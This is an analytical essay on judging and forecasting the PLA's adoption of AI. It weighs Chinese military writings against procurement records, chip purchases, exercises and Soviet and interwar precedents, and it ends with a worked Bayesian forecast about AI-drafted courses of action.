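Much of the vocabulary in Chinese military writing on AI is American. Chinese authors write about the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), which the American officer John Boyd devised, and about people "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. Their term "algorithmic warfare" resembles one used by Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary. Kania found that PLA researchers had closely followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon effort to regain a technological lead through AI and robotics. Chinese officers can now study how AI helped plan American strikes in Iran.

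So a passage about machines speeding up decisions may describe an American programme, a worldwide fashion or a Chinese project. Analysts reading Soviet journals had the same problem of attribution. It helps to ask whether the passage would make equal sense in an American journal. An article on faster decisions would, but some of Takagi's authors applied the technology to Chinese problems. Some proposed using groups of autonomous weapons to control the deep sea and attack a superior fleet from below, and others wanted unmanned systems to watch China's long land borders.

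Adapting an idea is not the same as planning to use it. A plan needs someone to carry it out, money and a date, and *PLA Daily* articles rarely include any of these. A borrowed idea can become a plan as easily as a home-grown one, so finding the American original is no reason to dismiss it. But an article that borrows an American idea adds little to what an analyst would have expected anyway.

### The obstacles Chinese experts name

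From 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published between 2020 and 2022, Bresnick selected 59 whose authors discussed obstacles. PLA officers and scholars wrote 20 of these, arms industry researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the writers thought the United States was ahead.

Chinese experts' complaints were often concrete. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the PLA recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it, so other units could not train their systems on it. Others worried that China had no recent combat data and that its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of a real war, so a model trained on them might fail in battle. Data links were fragile and short of bandwidth, a particular problem for swarms because their members must constantly exchange information. Experts also wanted common technical standards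 and better testing, and they doubted that soldiers would trust a system that could not explain its advice.

Admissions like these deserve more weight than predictions of victory, since their writers were addressing other Chinese experts and risked trouble by criticising the PLA. But some had an interest in finding gaps. The vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance complained that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones, and called for government funding of sensor companies. Marshal Ogarkov's warnings about Soviet shortages also served both to report a weakness and to argue for more funding.

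The list is also becoming outdated. Some authors wrote that AI could not reason beyond mathematical calculation, which is no longer true. But better models do not digitize the PLA's paper records or give it combat experience to learn from.

### May AI replace commanders?

Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for statements that a human commander keeps the final decision. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The number of articles mentioning AI grew almost as fast, so the share of them containing such a statement rose only from about 5 to 6 per cent. The message hardly changed. In a typical example from New Year's Eve 2024, a contributor wrote that AI should be "enhancing rather than replacing human agency", as reported in The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

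Lim considered this alongside Xi's purge of the high command. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. That left two of the commission's seven members, Xi and a career disciplinary officer. Bresnick and two colleagues had argued from PLA purchasing documents that leaders who distrusted their officers might turn to AI to compensate for them. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* similarly suggests that continued corruption could lead the leadership to seek AI-enabled command as a safeguard against disloyalty. Lim thought Xi might be betting on AI in this way, and that the newspaper's consistent position showed the military had never endorsed that bet.

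The counts are useful, but the second inference is shaky. *PLA Daily* belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, so its line is also his, at least formally. The newspaper would hardly print that he meant to replace untrustworthy generals with software, even if he did. Pollpeter and Kerrigan likewise found no article proposing AI as a remedy for weak officers, and the same constraint could explain that absence. The 153 articles resemble the statements of Soviet marshals who repeated an approved phrase, so an analyst should count them as little more than one source.

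Lim's more telling finding is that no author wrote that frightened officers might send up false readiness reports, which would then corrupt the AI that learns from them. About 340 articles connected AI with the quality of its data, and many others dealt with false reporting in general. Lim cautions that officers may see the connection between false reporting and corrupted AI but be unable to publish it. In regulations at the end of 2025, the commission itself warned against "fabricated training results." The danger of corrupted data is greatest for systems that depend on human reports, such as planning aids, and much smaller for those that depend on sensors.

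"Final authority" can also mean very little. A commander who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation keeps the authority and the blame, but the machine makes most of the decision. Authors who predict that AI will dominate command can therefore accept the official line without changing their forecast. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* describes a program that researchers gave supreme command in computer wargames at a PLA university in Shijiazhuang, because too few real commanders were available to take part. This is good evidence of research, but the program did not command real troops.

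### Grading one article

*理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, 2026), published in *PLA Daily*'s Military Forum on 24 November 2026, describes four ways AI changes how armies understand a battle. People and machines would work together, with people making qualitative judgements and machines doing the calculations. Algorithms would filter an excess of information, whereas commanders once had to guess from too little. Commanders would use estimated probabilities to choose a good enough plan instead of looking for a perfect one. The system would also correct its own knowledge as the battle went on.

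| Test | What the article offers | Value to a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Two names, with no rank or post | Low |
| Venue | Official newspaper, opinion forum | Moderate: the editors allowed it |
| Subject | War in general, not the PLA's own forces | Low |
| Named systems | None, only techniques such as deep learning | None |
| Units | None | None |
| Dates | None | None |
| Money | None | None |

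The article supports the modest claim that PLA authors may publicly describe AI as a partner in command, but it is very weak evidence that the PLA is about to field such a system. In 2023 the newspaper ran 40 theory articles on AI and military decisions, more than three a month. An analyst should expect another this month whether or not a system is about to be fielded, so the article's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

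It offers no evidence about performance either. Zhang and Meng wrote that soldiers, drones and command posts would share information so that the rest could keep operating if an attack destroyed a headquarters. This is a requirement, like the Soviet time limits for a strike. Meeting it depends on the data links that Bresnick's experts had described as fragile, and Zhang and Meng did not explain how the links would survive jamming.

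One sentence near the end of Zhang and Meng's article is more interesting than the grades suggest. They wrote that the advantage would no longer depend on whose experience was richer, but on whose cognitive system was more advanced and adaptable. They left strategic judgement to people but omitted the usual assurance that the commander has the final decision. This is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's long insistence on the human commander, and the article appeared ten months after Xi removed two of his most experienced generals. A single article can't show that the official line is changing, but an analyst would have reason to think so if several senior authors dropped the assurance over the next year and the commission's own regulations also changed.

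## Checking Chinese writings against purchases, exercises and fielded systems

A procurement notice is better evidence of what the PLA is doing than an article like Zhang and Meng's, because the buying unit has to describe a product, set a deadline and usually discuss a price. The PLA posts large numbers of these notices online, and American researchers have used them to work out what kinds of AI it wants. They know far less about what happens after a company delivers. In October 2025 the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR) concluded that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, because they lack systematic and reliable information. The main procurement studies of 2026 include much the same warning.

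### What the PLA requests and what it buys

Most of this research comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Bresnick works. CSET's first study, from 2021, covered contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) used award notices, which name the winning company. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) used requests for proposals, in which a unit describes what it wants before awarding a contract.

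| Study | Records | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET (2021) | 343 AI contracts, from more than 66,000 records | 2020 | AI made up about 1.9 per cent of public PLA contracts |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 AI award notices | 2023–24 | 1,560 organisations won at least one |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI requests | 2023–24 | Requests covered land, air, sea, space, cyber and psychological operations |

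The contracts are small, averaging about $256,000 across the 2,090 of 2,857 awards that list a price, for a total of $535.5 million. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, and many requests gave companies only three to six months to deliver. The PLA seems to be trying many cheap ideas and expecting some to fail, which is a sensible way to learn about a new technology. But an army can run thousands of trials without changing how its regular units fight, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the requests had produced working systems that the PLA adopted.

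The award notices are better evidence about suppliers. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. But 11 of the 15 that did the most business were state arms companies or research institutes with military ties. The PLA can therefore draw on a strong commercial AI industry as well as its traditional suppliers, an advantage Soviet planners never had.

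Spending totals are easy to misread because they cover different things. CSET's first study estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, while the contract prices published for 2023 and 2024 come to about $268 million a year. These figures can't be used to measure a change in spending, because the first is a rough minimum for all spending and the second leaves out every secret contract and the 767 public ones without a price. In the later data, the number of AI awards the PLA published rose by 20 per cent, from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues give the rise as 16 per cent.

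The 9,000 requests include early statements of intent as well as formal tenders, so one purchase may appear more than once, and the PLA doesn't have to publish every award. The ratio of 2,857 awards to 9,000 requests, about a third, is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often a request leads to a contract.

Public notices over-represent some kinds of AI, because the PLA uses them partly to reach commercial companies it has not worked with before. A secret order to a state missile maker would not appear in them. Probasco and colleagues at CSET also counted anything that might support AI, including data collection and virtual reality. They used a language model to sort the notices and checked a sample by hand. The notices have since disappeared from the web, and the researchers withheld references to individual ones because of their sensitivity, so other analysts can't easily check their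 reading.

### Patents, parades, exercises and official reports

Other sources cover some of what procurement notices leave out, but each has its own faults.

| Source | What it can prove | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | A unit wanted or bought a particular product | Secret purchases are missing, and delivery and use are unknown |
| Patents and technical papers | Researchers are working on an idea | Authors benefit from impressive results, often from small tests |
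| Parades | A vehicle or aircraft exists, at least as a prototype | Nobody can see the software or count the working examples |
| Exercise reports | Troops have handled the equipment | Planners can script the outcome, and units can falsify results |
| Satellite images | How many large aircraft and ships there are, and where | A piloted and an autonomous version may look the same, and small drones fit in a shed |
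| The Pentagon's annual reports | What American officials are willing to state publicly | They rarely show the underlying evidence, and it may be old |

At its September 2025 parade, China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade is good evidence that China is building such machines, but it is no evidence that they can operate autonomously, because trucks can carry drones through a parade.

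The most recent Pentagon assessment, the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), reports that AI and unmanned systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises, which no procurement notice could establish. But it gives no numbers, units or results, and most of what it describes took place in 2024. It also says that language models "are useful for" cyber operations, military decisions and influence campaigns, which is true of any country's models and doesn't show that the PLA uses them this way. It describes the PLA as continuing to experiment with AI and still developing the theory, doctrine and operational concepts for intelligentized warfare.

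### AI for command decisions

Chinese authors write more about command than about any other use of AI, and procurement records show that PLA units want AI for command too. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software to predict unrest from news and social media, help set military objectives and allocate resources, and combine intelligence reports about the same target. One request appeared to be for several AI models that would work together on video, images, speech and text.

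None of these studies identifies a PLA headquarters that plans operations with AI. NBR described AI-enabled battlefield command as the next development PLA researchers foresee, though a distant one, and named unreliable data, bias and a shortage of skilled people among the obstacles. The PLA would certainly keep a working command system secret, so the lack of a published example is only limited evidence that none exists. But anyone who believes such a system is in regular service has to rely on something other than published sources.

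### Swarms

The evidence for swarms is stronger. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, describes another request, for a command system that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to control a group of unmanned vehicles. China is also developing drones that find targets and coordinate attacks with one another.

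ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) reports that the PLA was already investing heavily in swarms and in large, sophisticated reconnaissance drones before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This spending is evidence that the PLA intended to build what its writings described. But the PLA chose its approach before it could see how much of the fighting in Ukraine would be done with cheap drones, most of them steered by a person. The public record does not establish how many swarm units the PLA has, or whether a large swarm keeps working when an enemy jams its links.

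### Target recognition

Requests for target recognition were among the most specific. PLA units wanted software that combines satellite, radar and video images, spots camouflaged people, and helps missiles distinguish a target from its background. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, locating and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike.

Some of these requests may not concern weapons. The Chinese word for "target", *mubiao*, can also mean any object a computer is meant to detect. Probasco and colleagues counted doubtful cases when they looked at space systems.

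A request may also be a sign of weakness. Many documents asked for AI to recognise submarines from underwater sound. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes anti-submarine warfare as still an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy. The two findings are consistent, because a navy that could already find American submarines would have less need to ask companies for help.

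Jones and colleagues also judged that the PLA could have serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, hitting and assessing targets that nobody had planned to strike. The Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex was meant to do this, and the Russian army struggled with it in 2022. The study draws partly on interviews with military personnel from six places, including Japan, India and Taiwan, who had dealt with the PLA directly, but mostly in peacetime encounters, which don't involve completing a strike. Jones and colleagues also set out to examine weaknesses, because they thought other analysts paid too much attention to strengths.

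### Logistics

Researchers study logistics less than drones, although it may be where AI is easiest to adopt. In 2021 CSET listed predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail, among the PLA's main uses for the AI it was buying. McFaul and colleagues found logistics systems among the awards for 2023 and 2024, but did not report how many units used them.

Jones and colleagues list "fabricated logistics and maintenance books" among the possible effects of corruption. False inspection records would cause errors in maintenance software, just as false readiness reports would in a planning aid. Engine sensors would help, but the published studies do not show how much of the PLA's equipment has them.

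### Chinese language models in military use

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. By March, a military unit in Anhui Province was asking for a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attack and defence) that worked with DeepSeek's models. In August, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, answering questions, drafting documents, and analysing flight paths and images. Much of this is the kind of staff work many offices now do with AI.

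Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in October 2025 that dozens of PLA procurement documents had named DeepSeek over six months. The procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in that time, so even 100 such documents would be one in 45,000. But most of the other notices have nothing to do with AI, and a unit can buy a DeepSeek-based system without naming DeepSeek. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that referred to DeepSeek but could not verify all those Jamestown had seen, according to BusinessWorld.

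In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported more examples. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of their findings, describes PLA interest in running DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated networks for software development, and in using AI to write medical records and support doctors' decisions. The committees also reported that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI company, several times, most recently in August. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed there. The committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of American federal contracts, so they had a reason to emphasise military connections.

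The House findings, Jamestown's count and CSET's examples all depend heavily on procurement documents. There is also a little evidence of actual use, though in a design office. In 2025, a senior engineer at an aircraft design institute in Shenyang, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek.

PLA researchers disagree about how good the models are. Some praised DeepSeek for running on modest Chinese hardware. Others found that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that tests had used small samples. By Jamestown's account, researchers at an army academy thought R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and preferred the "more compact" V3, though it reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and both have 671 billion parameters. The academy's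 researchers or their readers may have confused V3 with one of DeepSeek's smaller models. An analyst who took the passage at face value would expect small drones to carry a model too large for them.

Chinese researchers have also reportedly used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Reuters). Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, lets a laboratory with few chips copy some of what a company with many chips has achieved.

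### The search for Nvidia chips

In June 2026 two investigations examined how military institutions in China had tried to obtain Nvidia's AI chips, many of which the United States has restricted since 2022. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for the data company WireScreen and traced a network of 374 companies. More than 540 records named a particular chip. Nearly half of these requests were for the A100 and A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* describes a cybersecurity unit that wanted A100 servers to crack passwords.

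WireScreen announced that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips, while The Wire China wrote that the PLA had "sought" them. "Sought" is the safer word for the whole set of records, because a tender can fail to produce a purchase. The records also begin three years before the first export controls, so some of the purchases would have been legal.

The other investigation, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military*, found that Chinese universities with military ties had been pursuing the more powerful H200 since at least June 2025. Some tried to buy through brokers and others to rent computing power, often in fairly small amounts. Sizov reports at least seven laboratories and names Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, two of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA.

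C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found purchases as well as requests. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The true number of chips is probably higher. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) warns that buyers often hide them inside large orders for many products.

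Fifty-six chips would fill only seven standard servers, but that can be plenty for running a model rather than training one. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100 chips to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a smaller one from Alibaba. At two bytes per parameter, the DeepSeek model takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so two chips can store the model, and the laboratory would have had capacity to spare. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but commercial companies do that work, and the PLA can use the result.

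Those companies may have had legal ways to get good hardware. Profit's *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports concern in Washington that firms such as Alibaba could use Nvidia's best chips by buying servers overseas. In December 2025 the US government also made it possible to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China under license.

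China is trying to rely less on American chips. Many PLA notices require domestic technology, and Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Beijing told data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. One of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools went to 100 Trust, a private company whose machines run mainly on Huawei processors. The Pentagon judged that China still trailed the West in the most advanced AI chips in 2024. That lag is a much smaller problem than the Soviet shortage of microprocessors, because the PLA can buy usable chips at home, though it would like better ones.

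### What a three-month gap leaves open

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The PLA can run such a model on its own isolated network without the developer's permission.

A three-month lead in AI models matters little compared with the time an army needs to change how it works. Suppose an American command receives a new model in January and a Chinese command receives an equal one in April. If the Americans take five years to connect it to their sensors, test it and retrain their staffs, and the PLA takes three, the PLA finishes 21 months earlier. If the PLA takes seven years, it finishes 27 months later. Probasco and colleagues similarly caution that the lead of US companies in AI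 models does not guarantee that the US military will be better at deploying them.

Benchmarks also test skills that a model can learn largely from public text and code. But a model that recognises submarines needs recordings that aren't public, preferably of American submarines in the waters where the PLA expects to meet them. The quality of PLA records, which Chinese experts criticised, similarly limits planning software.

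Integration depends on whether the army, navy, air force and rocket force can share data and accept one commander's decisions. The PLA has created permanent joint commands over the past decade. Jones and colleagues expect these to help but think changing the services' habits will take continuous effort. They also list falsified training certificates among the risks of corruption, and units that have faked training on ordinary equipment may well do the same with AI.

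Trust is the hardest of these to judge from outside. If officers suspect that the leadership wants AI advice because it doubts their judgement, they have good reason to follow the machine, since disagreeing could look like incompetence. The PLA could therefore adopt AI advice quickly and still use it badly, with staffs approving plans they do not understand.

### Purges and corruption

The investigations of Zhang Youxia and other senior officers could slow adoption or help it. Jones and colleagues think it unclear whether the PLA is choosing replacements for purged commanders for their ability or their loyalty. A new commander with no allies may also hesitate to report that an expensive system has failed. But the purges also remove some people who might have resisted a new way of working.

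Erickson (2026) notes in *Latest Pentagon Report* that the Pentagon still saw China making progress toward its 2027 military goals despite the purges. That assessment came out in December 2025, a month before the defence ministry announced the investigation of Zhang, so it can't show whether the PLA has coped with losing most of its high command.

Corruption affects suppliers too. The PLA has suspended 100 Trust, a leading supplier, from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents. The suspension suggests that someone checks these documents, but also that the company thought it could falsify them without being caught.

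### Faster than expected, or slower than advertised?

The argument that China is moving faster than Western analysts expected relies mostly on the range and speed of its purchases. As late as 2021, Bassler and Noon thought the PLA lacked a formal plan. In the two years to the end of 2024, it published more than 9,000 AI requests. It was asking for DeepSeek tools about two months after R1 appeared, which is quick for any military bureaucracy. CSET's first study had already put the PLA's investment in AI at roughly the American level. McFaul and Bresnick concluded in 2026 that the PLA was "moving quickly to develop and deploy military AI systems", but also wrote that the requests did not support comprehensive claims about adoption.

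Analysts who think the PLA's adoption of AI trails its rhetoric can point to its purchases. Writers in *PLA Daily* expect AI to dominate decisions from planning to combat, but the purchases whose use is clear are often for translation, document drafting and image analysis. The Pentagon found that the PLA was still working out its doctrine, and Jamestown called its adoption of DeepSeek "nascent". Jones and colleagues add that the PLA may struggle with joint operations and fast targeting, the areas AI would have to improve to change the course of a war.

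Most of this evidence is compatible, because the first group mainly describes effort and the second mainly describes results. The PLA is clearly trying hard to adopt AI. Swarms and target recognition are probably the closest to regular use in combat units, since the drones and sensors exist and unmanned systems appear in exercises. AI that plans and directs large operations is probably much further away, but the evidence for this judgement is the weakest, because the PLA would hide such systems most carefully.

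NBR suggests watching whether Chinese civilian organisations succeed in using AI to make decisions, as an indirect measure of how soon the PLA might do so. The check is useful because Chinese companies have the same models as the PLA and many of the same engineers. But it will probably make the PLA look more advanced than it is, because a delivery company gets fresh data from every trip and has no enemy trying to corrupt that data.

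## Comparing the cases and working through a forecast

The results are uneven across the six cases and four questions. Each cell below shows how well the texts or their readers did, or what the evidence supports so far.

| Case | Will the technology change war? | Does the rival intend to adopt it? | Will the rival field it? | Will it work in battle? | Lag from first description to fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
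| US intelligence estimates, early 1980s | Too cautious | Mostly right | Right about the complexes, poor on dates | Sensible doubts, never tested | None in regular service by 1991, 12 years after the term appeared |
| FitzGerald on conventional war, 1987 | Accepted the Soviet view | Right direction, wrong date | Little evidence | Little evidence | As above |
| Los Alamos dispute, 1989 | Little disagreement | Economy group closer | Doctrine group too hopeful; longer-term view untested | Not at issue | As above |
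| Pentagon assessment, 1992 | Largely right for air strikes | Overrated rivals' reasons to compete | Right for the United States, too early for rivals | Worked against weak opponents | United States: about 25 to 30 years |
| Russian texts and Ukraine | Right about speed and sensors, wrong about manoeuvre | Right | Partly by 2022, in large numbers by 2024 | Slow in 2022, better later | About 45 years from 1979 |
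| Chinese texts on AI | Open | Strong evidence that it does | Many trials, no confirmed AI command system | Untested | Open; nine years since Xi's 2017 call |

The lags are rough because they are measured from different starting points. The American lag runs from the mid-1970s to the years after September 2001. Marshall recalled in a foreword to Krepinevich's assessment that the United States was laying the groundwork in the mid-1970s.

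In the finished cases, officers described the next kind of war fairly well, and readers could learn something about intentions from their writing. The texts were a poor guide to fielding, which took decades and depended on money, factories and a reason to hurry. They were an even worse guide to performance in battle.

### Where the Soviet analogy breaks down

Most of the differences between China now and the Soviet Union in 1984 should help China field systems faster. Soviet factories could not make enough good chips for reconnaissance-strike complexes. Jones and colleagues describe a Chinese defence industry that builds ships, aircraft and tanks quickly, and a state that spends heavily on AI and quantum technology.

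China also has a commercial AI industry, so a PLA officer who writes about AI planning can probably try a crude version of it the same day on a Chinese company's model. Soviet theorists who wrote about automated command had to wait for a military laboratory to build the computer.

Software also changes faster than weapons. A major Soviet advance took about a decade to become a weapon, while many PLA notices set deadlines of only a few months. An army can copy a program to fifty headquarters at almost no cost, without the factory that fifty new radars would need. This comparison slightly overstates software's speed, since a staff must learn to use a program before it is any help. Even so, a forecaster who applied a 25-year lag from the older cases to Chinese planning software could predict its arrival far too late. The forecaster would also have less evidence to work from, because satellites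 can't photograph a software update the way they can a missile launcher.

The last difference affects performance more than speed. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so even the PLA's own commanders have little evidence of how well it would fight. Jones and colleagues also think the PLA's dual command, in which a military commander shares authority with a political commissar, could slow decisions in combat. Software that drafts a plan in a minute helps little if the two then take an hour to agree on it. Jones and colleagues add that any military, including that of the United States, would face serious trouble in a war between major powers.

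### American intelligence between the world wars

Four of the six cases concern the same Soviet theory, which is a narrow basis for any rule. In *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002), Thomas Mahnken, a professor of strategy at the US Naval War College, studied nine cases between 1918 and 1941 in which American Army and Navy intelligence tried to follow new weapons and methods in Japan, Germany and Britain.

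American intelligence on foreign military innovation between the world wars had a mixed record, according to a review by Forest (2003), *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years*. Sometimes the Americans missed an innovation completely, and sometimes they collected accurate facts without seeing what they meant. They learned many German secrets through talented attachés and good relations with German officers, though they still understood German air doctrine and missiles poorly. They did worse with Japan because of Japanese secrecy and their own preconceptions about how the Japanese fought. China today is much closer to the Japanese case than to the German one.

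Mahnken found that intelligence organisations were more inclined to monitor established weapons than to search for new ones. They also noticed small improvements to weapons proven in war more readily than ideas nobody had used in combat. Both habits reappear later in the CIA's list of separate improvements to Soviet air raids and in the counts of Russian tanks before 2022. The interwar analysts relied heavily on attachés and observers, so the problem cannot come only from reading doctrine.

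His remaining finding is the most useful one for forecasting China's military AI. Analysts recognised a foreign innovation more easily when their own services were exploring the same thing. American forces are developing AI planning aids, so American analysts will probably recognise a similar Chinese one. They are more likely to miss a use that American officers would not think of, such as using AI to make up for commanders whom the leadership distrusts.

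Intelligence could also be useful without a forecast. Reports on Japanese landings in China influenced the design of American landing craft, and what attachés learned from the German and British armies helped shape American tank forces.

### A question with a date and a test

"Will China use AI in command?" is a bad forecasting question because two people could look at the same evidence in 2029 and disagree about the answer. A better question is whether, by 31 December 2028, public evidence will show a PLA theatre command using AI-generated courses of action in a named joint exercise. A theatre command is a regional headquarters that would direct forces from several services in a war. A course of action is a proposed plan for which units go where, when and in what order.

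The exercise needs a name so that everyone can tell which event counts. In December 2025 the Eastern Theatre Command held one called "Justice Mission-2025", as the state news site 中国网 (2025) reported in *东部战区开展“正义使命-2025”演习*. Not all Chinese military activity has such a clear label. In *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, Yang (2026) examined China's surge in the Western Pacific in October and November 2026 and judged it more likely to be several overlapping operations than one coordinated exercise. People would have disagreed about which event a question on "the big autumn exercise" referred to.

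For evidence, the forecaster could accept an official Chinese account or a Pentagon report, provided it names the command and the exercise and states that software generated the options. This rule excludes several things that sound close:

- The AI commander at the PLA university in Shijiazhuang would not count, because its makers keep it "strictly confined to a laboratory", in the words of Stephen Chen in the *South China Morning Post*.
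- Company claims would not count either. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes a Chinese military language model, Tianji, that a theatre command supposedly uses to plan ammunition transport. It also repeats a claim that a joint command centre used Tianji to cut a cycle running from threat assessment to damage assessment to eight seconds. The seller has every reason to make such claims, and nobody outside can check them.
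- AI in the training of a single unit would fall short. In October 2026 Zhang Kejin and colleagues, in *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战*, a *PLA Daily* report, described a Rocket Force brigade fighting a simulated drone. The crew jammed it, the exercise directors announced that the jamming had failed, and the drone closed from five kilometres to one. AI helped run the simulated enemy and grade the crews, but it did not draft the brigade's plan.

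The nearest match is a training model that Defense One (2025) found in Chinese military commentary. In it, wargame software quickly generates courses of action, and instructors watch whether officers override a wrong one and can explain why. If a theatre command did this in a named joint exercise and the PLA reported it, the answer to the forecast question would be yes.

### Working through the numbers

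Every number in this forecast is illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and a different analyst could reasonably choose others.

The method comes from Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's research on it and described it in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. In Zlotnick's example, a foreign state moves troops to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2.

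The claim is that at least one theatre command will have fielded software that drafts courses of action by the end of 2028, meaning that its staff regularly uses it. Suppose the forecaster starts at 30 per cent. The PLA has the models, the money and Xi's orders, which argues against a much lower figure. But joint training is still unsettled. *The PLA's Joint Operations Training Reform Remains in an Exploratory Phase* (Tang 2026) bases its conclusion on a January front-page article in *PLA Daily* about the Southern Theatre Command. Headquarters that are still learning to plan together are poorly placed to hand part of the planning to software.

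1. A probability of 30 per cent means odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.429.
2. On 14 July 2026 *PLA Daily* published *推动智能化指挥控制能力跃升*, an article urging a leap in intelligent command and control. Suppose such an article has a 99 per cent chance of appearing if fielding is coming and a 90 per cent chance if it is not. The ratio is 1.1, the odds rise to 0.471, and the probability becomes 32 per cent.
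3. A theatre command then posts a procurement notice for software of exactly this kind. Suppose the chance of that is 60 per cent if fielding is coming and 20 per cent if it is not. The ratio is 3, the odds rise to 1.414, and the probability becomes 59 per cent.
4. If the public would see clear evidence of fielding only half the time, the forecast is half of that, or 29 per cent.

The evidence nearly doubled the probability of fielding, but the forecast ended slightly below its starting point of 30 per cent because the question is about what the public will see. The notice accounted for nearly all of the increase in the probability of fielding, and without the article the forecast would still have been 28 per cent.

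The notice in step 3 is imaginary but plausible. Probasco and colleagues found at least one real request for software to help operational-level commanders with "programmatic planning" for major events. A forecaster who took that request into account when choosing 30 per cent should not count it again in step 3.

| Assumption changed | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Start at 10% | 13% |
| Start at 50% | 38% |
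| Ratio of 1.5 for the notice | 21% |
| Public evidence a quarter of the time | 15% |
| Public evidence three-quarters of the time | 44% |

The PLA clearly likes to advertise AI in training. Besides the Rocket Force story, a September 2026 *PLA Daily* article, *用AI思维促进实战实训*, described a fighter pilot getting an automatic tactical assessment after a simulated manoeuvre. But a theatre command's planning methods are secret, and the newspaper's usual line is that commanders decide. The PLA could protect those methods and still show a commander deciding by publishing a scene of a general choosing among three plans on a screen, so 50 per cent is a defensible guess for the chance that it would publicly show a fielded system. It could also stage that scene with software no staff uses. If the chance of a staged display without fielding is 5 per cent, the forecast rises to 31 per cent.

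The ratio of 3 is easier to dispute. "No fielding" covers two situations: the PLA tries out planning software but never adopts it, or it barely tries. Suppose a notice has a 40 per cent chance of appearing in the first situation and no chance in the second. If the two are equally likely, the average is 20 per cent, which gives the ratio of 3. But the PLA has made thousands of AI requests, so the second situation is very unlikely. Setting it aside raises the chance of a notice without fielding to 40 per cent and lowers the ratio to 1.5.

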